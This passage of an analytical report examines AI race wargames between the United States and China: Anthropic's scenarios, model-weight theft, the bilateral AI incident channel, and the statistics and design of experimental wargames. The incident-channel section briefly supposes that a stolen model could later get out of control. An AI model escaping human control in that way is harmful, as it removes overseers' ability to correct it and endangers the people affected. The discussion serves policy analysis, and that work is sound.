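Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two ways the US-China rivalry could stand by then, depending on what American policymakers do.

In the first scenario, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls, disrupts distillation and promotes American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match America's new 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. The United States and its allies set the rules for AI and have more leverage in negotiations with China.

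In the second scenario, Washington either doesn't act or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China's industry and armed forces adopt them faster, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries. Developers on both sides feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario. It competes with the Chinese companies it accuses, and the policies it recommends would limit those companies' access to chips, stop them from learning from its models and help American companies sell their models abroad. Its figures may still be right, and several come from other organisations, but its claims about cause and effect call for more caution.

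Anthropic's central claim is that compute decides the race and that Chinese companies stay close only through loopholes and distillation. The same facts would also fit if extra compute speeds up research less than Anthropic thinks, which would mean a lower exponent in the earlier calculation. The next two years may help to settle the question. Anthropic's explanation will look better if the November rule and the action against distillation work and the Chinese lag grows, but a lower exponent will look more likely if China loses much of its access and still stays six months behind.

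The two scenarios also leave out what happens in the middle of most race games, including the theft of a model's weights. One successful theft could temporarily erase a 24-month lead. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression, but Scott Alexander argued that China might attack data centres if it faced defeat.

### The case for adoption and manufacturing

Other analysts doubt that a lead at the frontier matters most. Kyle Chan describes Chinese policymakers as interested in spreading AI rather than reaching AGI, which fits Beijing's "AI+" programme to promote the use of AI across the economy and in machines such as robots. On this view, a year-old model that runs in most factories does more for a country than a better one that few companies have worked out how to use. Factories also matter in a war, because even if AI can quickly design an excellent drone, the country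 still has to build it in large numbers.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It ranks model intelligence first, but writes that China could overcome a deficit there by adopting near-frontier models faster and exporting them cheaply. It also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line.

Having the most capable model matters most where a new ability is useful at once. Anthropic says Mozilla used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model and a few weeks' head start could have looked for those bugs first. A lead of a few months can therefore be very valuable in a cyber conflict but make little difference to industrial output, because companies need years to change how they work.

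If adoption matters most, a stolen model keeps its value for longer, but China would need enough chips to run it for millions of users, and stealing the weights doesn't supply the chips.

### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry says it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but its spokesman still calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. He also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

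The agreement left most practical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents it would cover or what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a way to make its own companies report incidents. The two would then have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country was a likely trigger.

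Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States had established an AI dialogue with China and was setting up a channel. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The governments had planned a round of talks for that month, but searches found no account of it.

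The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at the regional summit there. Only BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails", so that claim needs confirmation.

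The meeting came three days after the new chip rule. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who count the rule among the threats to the improvement in relations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency asked for a similar channel, one that exists before a crisis. The channel may not work well for weight theft. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides the incidents it could handle into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that had stolen a model would have little reason to report it, but the channel could still help if the stolen copy later got out of control.

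### The games' assumptions compared with the record

"Unknown" in this table means that the public evidence to December 2026 doesn't settle the question.

| Assumption in the games | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People steal American AI secrets for use in China | Supported | The judge let Ding's seven trade secret convictions stand |
| The Chinese government directs the theft | Unknown | The judge found too little evidence of this in Ding's case |
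| China can steal a frontier model's weights | Unknown | No confirmed theft, but repeated breaches at AI companies |
| The victim soon notices | Unknown | Ding copied files for almost a year; weights may be easier or harder to monitor |
| China needs the weights to copy a model's abilities | Contradicted for models on sale | Distillation works without them, though nobody has measured its full effect |
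| China needs the weights of a model kept in-house | Supported | Distillation requires access to the model's answers |
| Chinese models are months behind, not years | Supported | Anthropic's "at least several months", with wide uncertainty |
| The United States has several times China's compute | Supported | Epoch AI's ownership figures and the chipmakers' roadmaps |
| One project controls most of China's AI compute | Contradicted so far | Several Chinese companies compete for a limited supply of chips |
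| More compute speeds up research in proportion | Unknown | China's small lag fits both a strong effect with loopholes and a weaker effect |
| American chip controls stay the same | Contradicted | Washington allowed H200 sales and later restricted overseas data centres |
| The two governments have no agreed way to discuss AI dangers | Contradicted on paper | They agreed on a dialogue and a channel in September 2026; whether the channel works is unknown |

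## What a set of exercise runs can establish

Even if the organisers of an exercise knew exactly how much compute each country had and how well each company guarded its weights, different players might still make different decisions. The conclusions a policymaker can draw therefore also depend on what the organisers set out to learn, how many groups played and what differed between them.

### What different games are for

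Elizabeth Bartels, who has studied the design of policy games at RAND, distinguishes four purposes in *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020). Each suits a different kind of conclusion:

| Purpose | What the organisers do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a system | Ask people with varied knowledge to work through a poorly understood problem | Which actors, links and disagreements matter, in these players' view |
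| Comparing conditions | Change one feature and keep the rest the same | Whether the change altered the players' decisions |
| Finding new options | Give the players a problem and a lot of freedom | That an option exists and deserves study |
| Evaluating performance | Put a particular plan under pressure and judge it by a standard set beforehand | Whether the plan met the standard in those circumstances |

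RAND's crisis exercises mainly explore a system. Red Kraken came closer to an evaluation, because the members of Congress had defences that could hold or fail. "Optimal China" compared conditions but ran each variant only once.

Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs of Robot Insurgency to sharpen the discussion. These changes help exploration but make the runs harder to compare, because a difference between an early run and a late one could come from the new wording. RAND's team plans to judge which policies are best only after it has enough runs of a scenario to look for trends.

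The results also depend on how broad the question is. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Bartels advised sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. The broad question "How would Washington react to a theft?" becomes narrow enough to test if it is rephrased as "Does a theft make American officials cut safety testing?"

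### Possible outcomes and gaps in plans

A single run can show that something is possible. For instance, one Intelligence Rising team did not notice that a promise not to hack was missing, which shows that negotiators can miss a dangerous omission.

A theft that succeeds on a die roll is weak evidence that a real theft would succeed. Officials who want to know whether a theft is feasible need security specialists to test a company's real defences.

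Organisers looking for gaps in a plan need the plan itself, the people who would carry it out and an opponent trying to defeat it. Suppose a plan requires AI companies to report a theft to an agency within 24 hours, and the players discover that the agency has no power to act on the report. One run is enough to reveal this gap, whether or not the players were typical, because officials can confirm it by reading the law.

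Success is harder to interpret, because a plan that six groups carry out without trouble could still fail as often as 46 percent of the time, by the calculation below.

### How many runs make an outcome common

An outcome can occur in every run of an exercise without being inevitable. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the results. When an outcome occurs in every run, the lower end of that range is the rate at which this would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. For two runs, that rate is about 16 percent, because 0.158 × 0.158 ≈ 0.025.

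| Runs with the outcome | 95 percent interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% to 65% |
| 0 of 43 | 0% to 8% |

Several of these rows match results from the race exercises. All four groups in Robot Insurgency discussed who was responsible for the attack, and RAND published six runs of Two Moonshots. Compute drove China's actions towards Taiwan in "around a third" of recent Intelligence Rising games, which could mean four of 12. The last row applies to delaying the final AI system for safety reasons, which was clearly rare in the 43 games if the facilitators remember correctly.

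Even these wide ranges apply only to similar players under the same rules, so they don't cover Chinese officials if none played. They also depend on the runs being independent, meaning that one run's result doesn't make the same result more likely in another. Shared facilitators, players from the same social circle and a well-known scenario can all make runs alike.

If three facilitators split 43 games about equally, and games with the same facilitator resemble each other moderately (a correlation of 0.2), they contain about as much information as 12 independent games. The upper limit on the probability of an outcome that never occurred then rises from 8 percent to about 26 percent.

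To show that an outcome is common, organisers therefore need many groups, fixed rules, varied facilitators and a written record of every game. They also have to define the outcome beforehand, because someone looking back over a long game can usually find an event that resembles "escalation" or "a breakdown of trust". Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues note in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that wargames have often been one-off events without rigorous data collection. If an outcome's true rate is near 50 percent, measuring it to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 independent runs.

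### Wargames as experiments

A high rate doesn't show what caused an outcome. Even if all 96 American teams retaliated after a theft, they might have taken the same actions without one. To test whether the theft was the cause, the organisers would need to compare these runs with otherwise identical runs that had no theft.

An experimental wargame provides that comparison. Researchers write two or more versions of a game that differ in one condition, then randomly assign groups to them. With many groups, random assignment tends to balance out other differences between the groups, including those nobody has measured. RAND couldn't attribute the choices of its all-official Robot Insurgency group to the players' jobs, because the players might also have differed from other groups in age, politics or knowledge of AI.

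*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) argues that wargames let political scientists study rare events for which other evidence is hard to get. It also discusses the difficulties, including who agrees to play and whether the results apply to anyone else. A survey is cheaper, but a game gives players time to argue with colleagues before they decide.

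*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), one of the largest studies of this kind, concerns cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Its game involved 580 players in 115 teams, at sites that included American universities and locations in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented country, Our State, in a crisis with its equally strong neighbour, Other State.

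Each team received two cards. One said whether Our State had a way to hack the system that controls Other State's nuclear weapons. The other said whether Other State had a similar way into Our State's system. The possible combinations made four versions:

| Version | Teams | Nuclear alert in the first, milder crisis | Nuclear use in the second, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can hack, and is vulnerable | 30 | 38% | 11% |
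| Can hack, not vulnerable | 27 | 41% | 21% |
| Can't hack, but is vulnerable | 29 | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 29 | 28% | 0% |

Schneider and colleagues found no support for the common theory that a country will rush to use its weapons if it fears losing control of them. Players on vulnerable teams often reported that their weakness made them more careful, although some teams gave junior commanders or automatic systems the power to launch. Teams that could hack the enemy were more aggressive. They trusted the cyberweapon even though the two cards described it in nearly the same uncertain terms.

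The difference in nuclear use is better supported than the difference in nuclear alerts. Only nine of the 97 teams that played the severe crisis used nuclear weapons, but all nine could hack. About half of all the teams could hack, so if hacking made no difference, this would happen about one time in 500. In the milder crisis, 22 of the 57 teams that could hack went on nuclear alert, compared with 16 of the 58 that couldn't. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

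The design also gave up much of the realism. The teams had no live opponent and nobody adjudicated their plans, so the game measures first reactions but not how a crisis would unfold. The two countries were equally strong. Schneider and colleagues wanted to test whether unequal power would change the results but didn't have enough teams.

### What a large experiment can still miss

Even several hundred games may not settle a question about causes. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games of SIGNAL, an online game in which three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for territory and resources. The two nuclear-armed players had only large nuclear weapons in 209 games, and also had smaller or more specialised ones in the other 216. Critics of these smaller or more specialised weapons fear that countries would be more willing to use them.

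The odds of nuclear use were 2 percent higher in the games with the extra weapons, a difference that Reddie and Goldblum couldn't distinguish from zero. Their published figures imply a 95 percent interval from roughly a one-third reduction in the odds to a 57 percent increase, so the weapons might have no effect or a moderate one in either direction. When the researchers gave people similar choices in a survey, they did find a statistically significant increase in escalation.

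Small experiments are easy to overinterpret. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 exercise in which the organisers randomly divided 29 experienced national security professionals between two rooms. Only the players in one room knew how advanced a rival's military AI was. The two groups' initial responses showed no statistically significant difference, and CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities "did not alter" how the players managed the crisis.

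With about 14 people in each room, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. If 30 percent of one room chose an option, about 80 percent of the other would have to choose it for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The players also talked to others in their room, so their choices weren't independent, and the study may have been closer to two observations than to 29. CSIS nevertheless argued from the result that AI "does not pose risks on its own", which is a broader claim than its data can support.

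### A test of weight theft in four versions

Researchers could adapt the cyber-nuclear design to the race between the United States and China. Each team would play senior American officials. The teams' briefings would differ only in whether China had just stolen the leading American model or was still six months behind, and in whether the United States had twice or ten times as much compute as China.

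| | United States has 2 times the compute | United States has 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | China is six months behind and could stay close | China is six months behind and likely to fall further back |
| Theft | China has the same model and could stay close | China has the same model but is likely to fall behind again |

Before the first game, the researchers would publish the outcomes they planned to count. The main one could be whether the team shortens safety testing of the next American model. Others could be whether it approves an attack on China's data centres or proposes talks. People who don't know which version of the game a team played would read its written plan and record these outcomes.

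The arguments in the earlier sections lead to different predictions. If officials react mainly to the size of their lead, as the leader does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a theft should make them cut testing. If they also understand that unequal compute reopens the gap, the theft should have less effect when the American compute advantage is tenfold. If they react mainly to the insult of the theft, the compute ratio should hardly matter.

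A theft of US model weights both insults the US and ends its lead, so a test of theft alone can't show which of the two officials are reacting to. To separate them, the researchers would need another version in which China catches up through its own research. If officials reacted strongly to the theft but not to the Chinese breakthrough, that would suggest they were responding to the theft itself.

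The number of teams depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect:

- **A large effect.** If theft raises the share of teams that cut testing from 30 to 70 percent, about 48 teams are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is 12 teams per version, or 240 people in teams of five.
- **A moderate effect.** If the share rises from 30 to 50 percent, the study needs about 186 teams, or 930 people.
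- **A combined effect.** To find out whether theft matters less when the compute gap is large, the researchers need roughly four times as many teams as they would for a simple effect of the same size.

The third question is the most interesting for the usual storyline, but it also requires the most participants, and few organisers could recruit several thousand suitable people. A realistic study might use 48 teams, look for large effects, and openly leave the combined effect unresolved.

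The researchers would also have to check what the players believed. In the severe crisis of the cyber-nuclear game, a little over 30 percent of the teams without the hacking tool still included it in their plans. Some teams in the "no theft" versions might likewise assume that China already had the model. The researchers could use a short survey at the end to ask players how far behind they thought China was and whether they thought it had stolen anything.

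A well-run version of this test could show that a theft causes American players to take more risks, but not that real officials would do so to the same extent or that China would attempt the theft.

### From the game to the world

The hardest question to answer with a game is how likely an outcome is in the real world, because how often it occurs in a game depends heavily on the format. In SIGNAL, Reddie and Goldblum's figures imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of the games with only large weapons. In the severe crisis run by Schneider and colleagues, 9 percent of teams did. SIGNAL's three competing players have more chances to use a weapon over five rounds than a team writing a single plan, but that difference doesn't show which figure is the better forecast.

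The historical figure is different again, since no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and whether writers leave out the political difficulty of the decision. A game about weight theft could also leave out political difficulty. A Chinese team risks a poor score if the Americans catch its spies, while real leaders might lose a trade agreement or a summit.

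The best-known success is the series of games the US Naval War College played between the world wars, many of which simulated a war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, later wrote that the games had anticipated everything in the war except Japan's suicide attacks. Bartels (2016) notes that senior Pentagon officials used the college's games to illustrate what wargaming can do.

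Nimitz was remembering the games years later, when he knew how the war had gone. The college had played so many versions that some were bound to resemble the real campaign. His comment is good evidence that the games prepared officers for a wide range of events, but to predict the war, the college would have had to state beforehand which version it expected.

Bartels's counterexample is Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002 that she calls a famous failure. The officer playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack, and the organisers refloated the ships and continued. The attack may have exposed a real weakness, but the final American victory proved very little because the organisers had overruled the first result.

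The disagreement about prediction is almost as old as political wargaming. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how the first political-military games came out of an argument in the early 1950s between RAND's mathematicians and social scientists over how to study nuclear war.

Organisers would have to build a record of forecasts to support a claim about likelihood. After each game, players could estimate the chance of specific events, such as a leading AI company confirming by the end of 2028 that a foreign state had copied its weights. Researchers could later compare those estimates with what happened, and with estimates from similar people who hadn't played. If the players were consistently more accurate than the others over dozens of questions, their games could be treated as some evidence of what is likely. Searches found no such record for any of the AI race exercises.

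### Effects on players and on policy

Many organisers would say they aren't trying to predict anything. The Hoover Institution at Stanford, which is building an open archive of wargames, says games don't predict what will happen in a crisis but can explain how and why an outcome came about. On this view, an exercise is worthwhile if officials practise working together, discover that nobody knows who is in charge, or take seriously a problem they had never considered.

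That is a reasonable defence, and organisers can check part of it. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enabling change* (2022), which concerns environmental policy games, lists three steps by which a game leads to change: the session takes place, it alters how participants understand the problem, and they act on what they learned. A count of runs or player hours measures only the first step.

There is little evidence on the second step for AI race games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues said an evaluation of their players was forthcoming. They did report that their own views had changed, with the three facilitators becoming more accepting of China winning the race, especially with an agreement in place. But the facilitators were also following rapid progress in real AI during those four years, so the games may not have caused the change.

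A better test would randomly assign half of a group of officials to play the exercise and the other half to spend the same time on a written briefing. Researchers would survey both halves before the session, immediately afterwards and six months later. To measure whether the exercise changed what officials did, they could ask how many in each half had since changed a plan, a budget or a reporting rule.

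A change in policy still wouldn't prove that the game was accurate. According to Schneider and colleagues, the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into an American nuclear command system, inspired President Reagan to order a major review of that system's weaknesses. A national directive on computer security followed in 1984. The film was fiction, and it influenced policy by prompting officials to ask a good question, which they had to answer with other evidence.

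The defence also limits what organisers can claim. If a game is for training, its report can list the skills players practised and the gaps they found. Smith and colleagues mostly stay within that limit, since they present the capabilities players asked for as candidates for further research and investment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues go further and conclude that good futures "almost always require coordination" between competitors. That may well be true, but their games had no comparison group, and the rules encouraged that result.
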